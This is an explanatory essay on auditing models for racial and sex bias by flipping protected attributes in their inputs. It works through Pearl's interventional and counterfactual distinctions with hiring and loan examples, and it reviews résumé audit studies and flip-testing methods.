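# Interventions, Counterfactuals and Flipped Attributes in Audits of Model Bias

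## What it means to audit a model by changing a protected attribute

One common way to test a machine-learning system for bias is to edit its input. An auditor changes only the part that states or signals a person's race or sex, such as a name, a pronoun or a box on a form, and checks whether the output changes. This edit is an input flip, the part changed is the cue, and the system under test is the audited model. Race and sex are protected attributes, meaning that law or ethics forbids certain differences in treatment based on them. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, point to growing legal interest in machine-learning systems. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminate.

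Hiring is the standard example. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave language models the same résumé under different Indian names and asked for a score from 0 to 100. For a mid-level IT job, the model GPT-OSS-120B gave both "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85. Nadar is a surname from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the Indian constitution protects, and Duraisamy is not. The researchers then removed the same two qualifications from both copies, which still differed only in the surname. Nadar's score fell to 55, while Duraisamy's fell only to 78.

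One pair proves little, so auditors usually run many pairs and compare averages. Roy and colleagues found no statistically significant association between surname category and score overall, and some of the sharpest gaps ran the other way. Gao and colleagues built 24,024 pairs of applications, four for each of 6,006 real American job postings. The two applicants in a pair had the same age, sex, schooling and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the White-named applicant got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or one of at most 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran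 (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five newer models rate identical profiles from 1 to 5. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Whether any of these gaps should be called "the effect of race" on the model's decision depends on what the phrase means. The phrase was already a problem in the experiment from which language-model researchers took their design.

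### Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment

Social scientists began testing British employers with fictitious job applications around 1970. Later work followed an American study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). They used written applications because these avoid the problems of two older methods. Wage surveys compare Black and White workers who seem similar to the researcher, but the researcher never sees everything the employer saw. Other experiments send trained actors, one Black and one White, to apply to the same employer, but coaching in dress and speech can't make two people identical, and the actors know what the study is for.

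Bertrand and Mullainathan took names from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979, choosing those whose frequencies differed most by race. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they would assume someone with that name to be. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not identify them as Black names, even though both were far more common among Black babies. The researchers altered real résumés and sorted them into higher and lower quality. For most job advertisements they sent four résumés, two of each quality, and randomly chose which résumé of each quality got a Black-sounding name. In 2001 and 2002 they sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago.

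Employers called back 9.65 percent of the White-named applicants and 6.45 percent of the Black-named ones. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A better résumé raised the rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for White-named applicants, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for Black-named applicants, a rise that chance could easily explain.

Because the names were assigned at random, the two sets of résumés were equally good on average. Employers who ranked them without regard to race would therefore have called both sets back at the same rate. The rates differed, so employers must have used race as a factor, which Bertrand and Mullainathan said matches the legal definition of discrimination. They also considered whether employers might instead want an interview pool that mirrors the population. If Black applicants were over-represented among those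 answering these advertisements, each would then have a lower chance of a callback. But such a rule should favour Black applicants for managerial jobs, for which few of them apply, and the gap there was the same as elsewhere.

According to a footnote in the paper, the effects strictly concern "the racial soundingness of names", and the paper uses the word "race" for ease of exposition. This distinction matters partly because a name can also signal other things, such as social class. It also matters because the applicants did not exist, so the experiment could not have changed anyone's race.

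Language models make the experiment cheaper and in one respect cleaner. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) used some 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names, compared with 4,870 in the original study. More important, no employer in Boston or Chicago received the same résumé under two names for one job, so the original evidence came entirely from averages over different documents. A language model can be given the identical document again with a new name and no memory of the first. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, did this with eight names per résumé and collected nearly a million summaries of candidates. They use labels such as "Black female" as shorthand for what a name signals, not as claims about anyone's actual demographics.

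### Structural causal models

Defining exactly what a flip measures requires some notation, most of it due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes and background factors. Background factors are the causes that the model leaves out, and they explain why two people of the same sex or race can still differ. A causal graph is a picture of this model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

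Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, uses a graph with three nodes, which is enough for the present purpose. Let A be the protected attribute, Q the applicant's qualifications and D the decision to hire, with U₁, U₂ and U₃ as background factors:

A = h(U₁)

Q = f(A, U₂)

D = g(A, Q, U₃)

Arrows run from A to Q, from Q to D, and directly from A to D. The arrow from A to Q represents influences such as earlier discrimination that kept a person from acquiring qualifications. The direct arrow from A to D represents an employer's reaction to the attribute itself.

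An intervention, written do(A=a), replaces the equation for A with the fixed value a and leaves the other equations unchanged. The change then passes along the arrows of the causal graph to the variables that depend on A, as Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) places questions about interventions on the second of three levels, above questions about association and below questions about what would have happened in a particular case.

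Setting a variable is different from observing it. Suppose an invented firm has equal numbers of male and female applicants, and 60 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women hold a certificate. The firm hires half of the men who hold it, 40 percent of the women who hold it, and nobody else. Two in three certificate holders are men, so the firm hires 46.7 percent of all holders. Giving every applicant a certificate is the intervention do(Q=certificate), which cuts the arrow from sex to certificate. Half of the holders are now women, and the firm hires 45 percent of all holders. The firm's hiring rates for men and women with certificates are the same in both calculations. The observed rate is higher only because, in this pool, holding a certificate is also evidence of being a man.

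The same firm shows how an effect divides. It hires 30 percent of the men who apply and 12 percent of the women, and since nothing in the graph causes both sex and hiring, the difference of 18 points is the total effect of sex. Part of it passes through the certificate and part does not. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives definitions for the parts, which for a change from man to woman come out like this:

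| Quantity | What changes and what stays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Sex changes, and the certificate follows | 12 − 30 = −18 points |
| Controlled direct effect | Sex changes, and everyone has a certificate | 40 − 50 = −10 points |
| Natural direct effect | Sex changes, and each man keeps the certificate status he had | 24 − 30 = −6 points |
| Natural indirect effect | Sex stays male for the firm, and certificates become as rare as among women | 15 − 30 = −15 points |

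The controlled direct effect depends on the level at which the certificate is fixed. The effect is zero if nobody has the certificate, because the firm then hires nobody. The natural direct effect avoids this choice by leaving each person's qualifications as they were. Unlike in a linear model, the natural direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total effect here, because the firm's preference for men affects only people who have the certificate.

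Courts have mostly cared about the direct part. An American appeals court ruled in 1996 that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same. Pearl treats the natural direct effect as a literal translation of that test. In the hiring case, it is how much the hiring of men would change if employers were told to treat men's applications as though they came from women. An input flip seems to carry out those instructions, since it changes the name on an application and keeps the qualifications the same.

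These definitions assume that the equation for one variable can change while the other equations stay the same. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) is among the works that dispute this assumption for race and sex.

### The audited model and the world

The arrow from A to D leaves out a step. An employer who screens applications on paper has access only to a name or a line on a form, not to the applicant's sex, and the same is true of a language model. *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019) includes this step in a model of hiring much like the one above, with one variable for the applicant's sex and another for the sex that the hiring committee assumes the applicant to have. An experimenter can hide the applicant's sex from the committee, or falsify or randomize what the committee believes it to be, without changing the applicant's sex or anything that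 had already followed from it.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the same distinction for algorithms in general, using separate symbols for an object's true features and the inputs given to the program. The two usually match because someone copies the features into the inputs, but an intervention changes an input without changing the true feature. To calculate the intervention's average effect, one fixes the chosen inputs, lets the remaining inputs vary as they usually do, and averages the program's output. This requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output, not how the features influence one another in the world. For one résumé, the effect is simply the output with the new name minus the output with the old name, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

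An audit involves two causal systems, the world and the model, and the direction of causation can differ between them. *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* (2017) describes a prediction model as a new data-generating process in which every input is a cause of the prediction, even if, in the world, the input is an effect of what is being predicted. For example, an infection causes a patient's fever, but in a diagnostic program the temperature reading causes the diagnosis. Entering a lower temperature may change the diagnosis without changing how ill the patient is.

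An auditor has complete control over the inputs to the audited model and can include combinations that rarely occur in the world. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) considers three predictors, one that uses only income, one that uses only age, and one that uses both. Because age and income rise together in the data, the three give nearly the same predictions, and the auditor can't tell them apart with ordinary data, however much there is. The auditor has to make up unusual cases in which income varies while age stays fixed.

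The auditor has no such control over the other system, which contains the person, the parents who chose the name, the schools, the earlier employers and the resulting record. The name on a résumé is informative about race only because of how this system works, yet, as Weinberger observes, an experimenter who assigns names at random breaks that connection. He reads the 2004 study as manipulating a signal for race. Someone who asks whether a rejected candidate suffered discrimination last week is presumably not asking what would have happened had she lived her whole life as a person of another race, in which case she might never have applied.

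"The effect of race" can refer to either system, and the two effects can differ. Suppose the invented firm replaces its recruiters with a program that reads only the certificate. An auditor who flips the applicant's sex in the input will find no change in any pair. Yet the program will pass 60 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, and if sex affects who gets a certificate, it also affects who passes. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) notes that a protected attribute may unfairly cause the outcome in the world, but the designers of a predictor can still choose how its output depends on that attribute.

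*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) draws both systems in a single graph for restaurant reviews. Arrows run from a diner's evening to the quality of the food, service, noise and ambiance, from these to the text of the review, and from the text to a program that predicts its star rating. Crowdworkers rewrote real reviews as if one aspect of the meal had been different, and other crowdworkers rated the results. In a toy example, a review that praises the lobster and complains about the waiter gets four stars, but gets two when edited to say the lobster was terrible. Each edit makes it possible to measure both the change in the program's output and the change in the rating that human readers give.

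If auditors edit a restaurant review to say that the lobster was bad, it is fairly clear what change in the world the edit represents. The kitchen could have served a bad lobster on the same evening, with the same waiter, and the diner would have written something close to the edited text. It is less clear what would have to have been different, and for whom, for a résumé to say "Emily" instead of "Lakisha" but still list the same school, street and previous jobs. Any audit of this kind has to explain when auditors can use an edit to the model's input to answer a question about the person the input describes.

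## How interventional and counterfactual questions differ

An example small enough to calculate by hand shows how far apart the two questions can be. An invented lender scores loan applications on two fields: x, the strength of the applicant's financial record, and a, a protected attribute that is either 0 or 1. The loan model gives a score of 10x + 5a, and the lender approves any score of 60 or more. In the world outside the lender, the attribute also affects the record:

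x = 4 + 2a + u

Here u is a background factor, equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 whatever the value of a. Half of the applicants have a = 1.

An applicant with a = 0 and x = 5 scores 50 and is rejected. An auditor flips the field a from 0 to 1 and changes nothing else. The score rises to 55, which is still a rejection, so the flip reveals no effect of the attribute on the decision. But according to the equation for x, the same applicant with a = 1 would have had a stronger record, scored 75 and got the loan.

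### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl associates his three levels of causal question with seeing, doing and imagining. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) describes each level as requiring more detailed information than the one below it.

Seeing means using one observation to infer another. If D is the lender's decision, P(D = approve | a = 1) is the share of applicants with a = 1 who are approved. These applicants have records of 5, 6 or 7 and scores of 55, 65 or 75, so the share is two-thirds.

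Doing covers what would happen if someone set a variable. P(D = approve | do(a = 1)) is the approval rate if everybody had a = 1. It is also two-thirds, because nothing in this world affects both the attribute and the record. Setting a = 0 for everybody gives scores of 30, 40 or 50 and no approvals, so changing everybody from a = 0 to a = 1 raises the approval rate from 0 to two-thirds. For the record x, seeing and doing give different answers, as they did for the certificate in the hiring example. Applicants with a record of 7 all score 75, but raising everybody's record to 7 would give an average score of only 72.5.

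Imagining concerns what would have happened in a case that already has an outcome. The rejected applicant's question can be written as P(Dₐ₌₁ = approve | a = 0, x = 5), where the subscript is the imagined value and the facts come after the bar. The expression involves both the actual world, in which the applicant has a = 0, and an imagined world in which the same applicant has a = 1. Formulas at the level of doing can't express this because each probability in them allows only one setting of the variables.

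*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) offers a practical test for distinguishing the two kinds of question. A question is interventional if it can be answered from the separate distributions of outcomes under each setting. It is counterfactual if answering it also requires knowing how the same person's outcomes under different settings are related. The classification depends partly on convention. The average effect of a treatment on the people who took it is counterfactual in Pearl's notation and interventional in Wu and Wang's, but a randomized trial can estimate it under either convention.

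Observational, interventional and counterfactual questions about the same drug can have very different answers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an invented example. Of the patients who take the drug, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who do not. But most of the patients who take it have a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug harms people without that resistance. If doctors gave it to everybody, 25 percent would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40 percent would. The family of someone who died without the drug might ask a counterfactual question, whether the drug would have saved that person. The answer is yes for only about 2 percent of the untreated patients who died. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate this figure because they wrote the equations behind the example.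 No trial could measure it, because nobody can go back and treat patients who have already died.

### The three steps of a counterfactual

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a procedure for such questions. It has three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

Abduction means inferring the background factors from the evidence. The applicant has a = 0 and x = 5, so 5 = 4 + 0 + u and u = 1. Action means applying the intervention do(a = 1). Prediction means solving the changed equations with the inferred value of u. The record is then 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, the score is 75, and the lender approves.

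Keeping u the same makes this a question about the same applicant. A value of 1 means that, for reasons the equation leaves out, this person's record is one point better than is typical for people with the same attribute. The procedure assumes that those reasons would still have applied. An intervention on the whole population needs no abduction, because u takes each of its values as often as before. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, explains the difference with a dice game. To work out how a past game would have gone after a different move, one has to know whether the die would have landed the same way. The same problem arises for a language model that samples its words at random.

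With less evidence, abduction gives probabilities for u instead of a single value. Suppose the lender deleted x and kept only a = 0 and the rejection. The lender rejects everyone with a = 0, so u could be −1, 0 or 1, and the chance that the applicant would have got the loan with a = 1 is two-thirds. If the lender had kept x, the chance would be 1 for x = 5 and 0 for x = 3, because x = 3 implies u = −1, and x would then have been only 5 with a = 1.

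Pearl contrasts two sentences to show why the action step has to change the model. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because Kennedy is dead, but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Judging the first sentence means adding information about the actual world while keeping the fact that Kennedy died. The second requires changing what Oswald did and working out again whether Kennedy dies.

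The loan file allows both readings. Suppose a clerk finds that someone misread the form and the applicant had a = 1 all along. A record of 5 then implies u = −1, an unusually weak record for a person with a = 1, and the correct score is 55. Now suppose the applicant really has a = 0. If the applicant had instead had a = 1, u would still be 1 and the score would be 75. The auditor's flip produces the same file as the clerk's correction, so it describes a possible applicant, but one whose background factor u is −1 rather than 1.

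The applicant with a = 1 and x = 7 is the better counterfactual comparison, even though the flipped file, with a = 1 and x = 5, looks more like the real applicant. A well-known objection to the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which is based on similarity between possible worlds, raises the same issue. Most people believe that if Nixon had pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started. But a world in which he pressed it and someone had disconnected the switch looks much more like ours than one where a nuclear war followed. Pearl's answer is that the action step makes the smallest change to the equations that gives the variable its new value, and disconnecting the switch is an additional change. Likewise, holding the applicant's record at 5 requires changing the equation for x as well as the attribute.

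### Why an experiment does not settle the applicant's case

The answer of 75 relies on the equation for x, which a real lender would not know. For people with a = 1, that equation gives x = 6 + u. Suppose that the truth for these people is instead

x = 6 − u

and that the equation for people with a = 0 is still x = 4 + u.

| Background factor u | With a = 0 | With a = 1, if x = 6 + u | With a = 1, if x = 6 − u |
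|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Record 3, score 30, rejection | Record 5, score 55, rejection | Record 7, score 75, approval |
| 0 | Record 4, score 40, rejection | Record 6, score 65, approval | Record 6, score 65, approval |
| 1 | Record 5, score 50, rejection | Record 7, score 75, approval | Record 5, score 55, rejection |

People with a = 1 still have records of 5, 6 and 7 in equal proportions. The loan model still approves two-thirds of people when a is set to 1 for everybody, and nobody when a is set to 0. Interventions on the record, alone or together with the attribute, also have the same results because the loan model has not changed. Every interventional distribution is therefore the same under 6 + u and 6 − u.

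The applicant's own answer is different. The facts a = 0 and x = 5 still imply u = 1, but with a = 1 the record would now have been 6 − 1 = 5. The score would have been 55, and the lender would have rejected the application. The applicant was therefore denied the loan because of a = 0 if 6 + u is right, but not if 6 − u is right.

The equation 6 − u could be right if, for example, u measured how far from the capital a person grew up. Credit unions in remote towns might lend mostly to people with a = 0, who build up good records there, while large banks in the capital prefer customers with a = 1. Growing up far away would then help people with a = 0 and hurt people with a = 1. The equation 6 + u fits a background factor that helps everybody equally, such as a habit of paying bills early.

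Suppose researchers could assign the attribute at random to a million people at birth. They would find an average record of 4 with a = 0 and 6 with a = 1, and would know both distributions almost perfectly. But each person would have only one value of a and one record, so nobody could tell whether someone who reached 5 with a = 0 would have reached 7 or stayed at 5 with a = 1.

A randomized trial can miss large differences in how a treatment affects individual patients. Wu and Wang describe two groups in which 40 percent of patients would survive without a treatment and 60 percent would survive with it. In one group the treatment saves 20 percent of patients and harms nobody. In the other it saves 50 percent and kills 30 percent. A trial would find the same benefit of 20 percentage points in both. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes a similar difficulty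 in simulated robot tasks. Two models can match on every visible movement but differ on which hidden friction or disturbance produced a particular run, and so on what a different action would have achieved in that run.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that cases like the loan example are normal and don't depend on specially chosen equations. They define one level as "collapsing" to a lower one, relative to a particular causal model, if every model that matches that model on all lower-level questions also matches it on all higher-level questions. If imagining collapsed to doing, experiments could answer every counterfactual question.

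According to their causal hierarchy theorem, collapse almost never happens, meaning that it has probability zero for a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over a certain space with many dimensions. Each point in this space represents all the structural causal models that give the same answers to every counterfactual question, and the points at which any level collapses to a lower one have a total volume of zero. The theorem covers models without causal loops that have finitely many variables, each with finitely many values. A corollary is that answering a question at one level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one.

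To prove that interventional distributions do not generally determine counterfactual probabilities, Bareinboim and colleagues take two settings of the background factors that lead to different outcomes and swap those outcomes with a small probability. They design the swap so that it changes some counterfactual probabilities but no interventional distribution. Replacing 6 + u with 6 − u is a cruder version of this method, since it swaps the records for u = 1 and u = −1.

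One example is a patient who took a treatment and died. The recovery rate is 50% with the treatment and 50% without it, so a trial would find no average effect. In one causal model, the treatment does nothing, and the patient would certainly have died anyway. In another, it cures half of the patients and kills the other half, and the patient would certainly have lived without it. Both models predict the same results in every possible experiment.

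The distinction between interventional and counterfactual questions does collapse in some special cases. If one variable always copies another and has no background factor of its own, we can learn everything about how it behaves from an experiment, even in individual cases. The loan model's score likewise depends only on x and a, so an auditor can find out exactly how it would have scored any other file. All the uncertainty about the applicant comes from the equation for the record. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) finds a related collapse for language models. If one conditions only on the root variable, which has no causes within the causal model, the counterfactual and observational distributions take the same form. They still differ in meaning, since the counterfactual distribution describes what might have happened and the observational distribution describes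 what did happen.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as proof that causal inference is impossible. Researchers often get from a lower level to a higher one by adding assumptions, and the theorem shows that they usually have to. These assumptions are difficult to check. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved a related theorem that data cannot statistically verify any assumption that would generally allow researchers to infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments. This holds even if researchers know the order in which the variables take their values.

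### Bounds, monotonicity and assumed equations

Even without such assumptions, an experiment can limit the possible answers. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives the tightest limits that data allow on the probability that one event caused another. Its formulas can be applied to the callback rates from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, which were 9.65 percent for White-sounding names and 6.45 percent for Black-sounding ones.

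The callback rates were 9.65 percent for applications with White-sounding names and 6.45 percent for those with Black-sounding names. Given these rates, the probability that an application that got no callback with a Black name would have got one with a White name is between 3.4 and 10.3 percent. It is lowest if every application that would succeed with a Black name would also succeed with a White one. In that case, 9.65 − 6.45 = 3.20 percent of all applications would succeed only with a White name, which is 3.4 percent of the 93.55 percent that fail with a Black name. The probability is highest if no application would succeed with both names. Then all of the 9.65 percent that succeed with a White name would fail with a Black one, which is 10.3 percent of the failures.

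The experiment is therefore strong evidence of discrimination overall but weak evidence about any one rejection. Without further information about the application or the employer, the chance that the name made the difference is between 3.4 and 10.3 percent. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible only if an exposure more than doubles the risk of harm. If there is no confounding, an increase that large means the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the harm. In the résumé experiment, a Black name raised the risk of hearing nothing from 90.35 to 93.55 percent, far less than double.

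Monotonicity, the assumption that a change never has the opposite effect in any individual case, narrows the range further. Here it would mean that no employer calls back an application with a Black name that it would have ignored with a White one. The probability is then exactly 3.4 percent. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classes this as an assumption rather than a possible experiment, because no trial can measure how many exceptions there are. Tian and Pearl give a partial test that requires both experimental and observational data, but data can pass it even when monotonicity is false.

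Wu and Wang also discuss a weaker assumption, that people who do well under one setting tend to do well under the other. This seems safe for the résumés, since a good application should help under either name. But it hardly narrows this range, lowering the upper limit from 10.3 to 9.65 percent.

An auditor of a language model can look for exceptions to monotonicity directly by submitting the same application under both names. In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and the Black-named applicant in 443. An experiment that compared only the averages would have found the same gap if 510 pairs had favoured White names and none had favoured Black names. Unless all 443 exceptions came from chance variation in the model's answers, monotonicity was false for this model.

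Monotonicity does not help with the rejected loan applicant. Under both 6 + u and 6 − u, changing a from 0 to 1 never weakens anybody's record or makes them lose a loan. Both equations also imply that two-thirds of the people with a = 0 would have got a loan with a = 1. They differ only in which people these are. For someone with a = 0 and x = 5, the results of every possible experiment are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 that they would have been approved with a = 1.

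The case can be settled by assuming rank preservation, which means that a person would occupy the same place in the distribution under either setting. The applicant has the best record that anyone with a = 0 can have, so with a = 1 the applicant would also have had the best possible record, which is 7. Rank preservation holds if the record always rises with the background factor, as it does under 6 + u but not under 6 − u. Assuming a linear equation gives the same answer here, because the attribute then adds 2 points to everyone's record. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, extend the idea to whole systems of equations. They identify classes of models, including one based on this kind of monotonic relationship with the background factors, in which suitable assumptions fix the answer to every counterfactual question.

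These assumptions are much stronger than they look, because the lender would have to know that whatever gives people with a = 0 a good record would also have given them a good record with a = 1. That is doubtful if banks and credit unions treat the two groups differently from place to place, and the lender's records contain no evidence about it. For questions of this kind, Wu and Wang recommend that researchers often treat a range, rather than a single number, as the main result.

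They also point out that the three-step procedure assumes each person's outcome under each setting is fixed. Statisticians usually treat such outcomes as random. If the applicant's record with a = 1 would have depended partly on chance, abduction and prediction have no single true value to recover. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that some writers, including the statistician Philip Dawid, have questioned whether such counterfactuals are meaningful at all.

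### What "counterfactual" means in machine learning

In machine learning, a "counterfactual example" is usually just an edited input. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, review a large literature on what could have happened if someone had changed a model's input in a particular way. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a standard reference, gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused because their annual income was £30,000, and what would have to be different for the lender to agree. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) traces the idea to a 2014 article.

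*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) gives the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation as the input closest to the original among those for which the model would give the desired prediction. If records contain only whole numbers, the closest input for the rejected applicant is a = 0 and x = 6, which scores exactly 60. Finding it takes the loan model and a measure of distance, but no equation for the world. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) objects to this omission and proposes checking such explanations against a structural causal model of the data.

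Sometimes an edited input and a counterfactual in Pearl's sense give the same answer. If the applicant's record had been 6, the score would have been 60, as it is when the record is edited, because only the score depends on the record in this example. Editing the attribute may give a different answer from the counterfactual, because the record depends on the attribute.

The word "counterfactual" can also mislead when it is applied to an interventional question. Wu and Wang discuss a fairness criterion called counterfactual parity, which requires the approval rate to be the same whether one sets a = 0 or a = 1 for everybody. An experiment could in principle test this. The loan model fails under either equation, with approval rates of 0 and 2/3. Counterfactual fairness, by contrast, requires each individual's decision to be the same under both settings.

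The flipped file, with a = 1 and x = 5, answers the counterfactual question of what the lender would have decided if it had believed that the applicant had a = 1 and the record had been the same. The answer is a rejection with a score of 55, whichever equation correctly describes the world. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) explains that an experiment can sometimes answer a counterfactual question like this one because, in some systems, the experimenter can give different mechanisms different versions of an input for the same person or object. The auditor does this by giving the loan model a = 1 while the applicant's record remains the one that developed with a = 0.

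## What an input flip changes in the model and what it leaves alone

Let f be the audited model, a the input field that records the protected attribute, and x the rest of the input. The result of a flip from a to a′ is

f(x, a′) − f(x, a)

The loan model's score is 10x + 5a, so changing a from 0 to 1 adds 5 points whatever the applicant's record.

The change in output after a flip is the direct effect of the flipped field, because the rest of the file stays the same. A direct effect can have the opposite sign from the total effect. Pearl uses the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages clots, so it could raise the risk directly while lowering it indirectly.

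An average over many flips depends on whose files the auditor edits. In the hiring example, changing every man's file to say "woman" lowers the hiring rate by 6 points. Changing every woman's file to say "man" raises the rate by only 3 points, from 12 to 15 percent, because fewer women have the certificate. *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* works through the women's version, in which only women apply and the committee assumes each is a man. Both averages are correct, so the auditor has to state which one they are reporting.

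### Why the flip is well defined for a model

Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, notes that the people who make the decisions choose the predictor's equation, for example by training a model, so it is not a mechanism of nature. They can also run it as often as they like. If the model is deterministic, an auditor can therefore observe both f(x, a) and f(x, a′). Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of the flip for that individual file, without any assumptions about background factors.

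Nobody can test two options on a person from the same starting state, even by trying one and then the other. *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (2016) points out that a patient who takes one medicine and later another is not in exactly the same state the second time.

Many language models choose their words partly at random, but an auditor who can see the model's probabilities can often avoid this randomness. In a credit-scoring test, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, 2026) took the probabilities a model gave to "Good" and "Bad" as its next word and used the share that went to "Bad" as the output.

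The auditor still has to choose which output to compare. In the loan example, a flip changes every score by 5 points but never changes a decision. The lender approves scores of 60 or more. Applicants with a = 0 have records of 3, 4 or 5, so adding 5 points raises their scores to 55 at most. Applicants with a = 1 score 55, 65 or 75, and the same people are approved after losing 5 points.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares a candidate's score before and after resetting the proxies, which are features that carry information about a protected attribute, to the values of a privileged group. It flags the candidate if the decision changes. An earlier version of the method used the proportion of the score's explanation that came from protected features. That proportion was worse than guessing at identifying the decisions that a flip would change (0.265,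 where guessing gets 0.5), because a candidate far below the threshold can have a high proportion and still have no chance of a different result. The size of the score change reached 0.963 on the same scale, but a high figure is expected because the same score change determines whether the decision flips.

### Editing tables, text and images

With tabular data, the auditor changes the value in one column and runs the model on that row again. *Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) automates this step, which requires the data to list the attribute explicitly and divide it into a few categories, ideally two.

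Text usually has no column for the attribute being flipped, so the auditor uses a program that swaps words from a list, such as "straight" for "gay". Swapping one word is often not enough. For example, replacing only "Christians" in "Christians go to church" gives "Jews go to church", when the natural counterpart is "Jews go to temple". In *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, Lohia (2022) therefore changes several words together and extends the lists beyond age, gender and race to nationality, disability and religion.

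A photograph has no column or word to replace, so the auditor has to produce a second picture, typically with an image-generating model. The new picture may differ from the old one in hair, make-up and lighting as well as in the apparent sex of the face. The auditor can still run the model on both pictures and compare the outputs, as with tables, but has to judge which pixels belong to the attribute and which to the rest of the input. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes fairness tests alongside explanations based on the smallest change that would alter a model's decision.

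### Early flip tests

Software engineers were among the first to turn the flip into a general test. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) defines a program's causal discrimination score as the fraction of inputs for which changing a given characteristic, and nothing else, changes the output. The paper's tool, Themis, needs only the program and a description of valid inputs. It runs the program on a random input, then on versions that differ only in the chosen characteristic, until one gives a different output or none are left. It repeats this with new random inputs until the score's margin of error is small enough.

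"Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination" describes a way to catch discrimination that comparisons between groups miss. For example, a program could give loans to a random 30 percent of purple applicants and to the 30 percent of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates would be equal, although the program treats the two groups differently. One of the 20 systems tested in the paper was a decision tree that its designers had trained on census data to predict income without discriminating by gender. The rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing gender alone changed the prediction for 11.27 percent of inputs. Gender must therefore have favoured one group in roughly 5.9 percent of cases and the other in 5.4 percent, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

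The score is easy to misread for two reasons. An input counts if any alternative value changes the output, so testing more characteristics can raise the score but never lower it. One system scored 0.05 percent for race, but 98.1 percent for race and country together. The inputs are also random combinations of census fields, so the decision tree's score of 11.27 percent does not estimate the share of real people the tree would treat differently.

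In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) applied the flip to programs that detect abusive comments. Their baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 percent chance. Their criterion, counterfactual token fairness, requires a model's score to stay within a set margin when one identity word replaces another. Across 35 such words, the baseline model's scores for short, harmless comments changed by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

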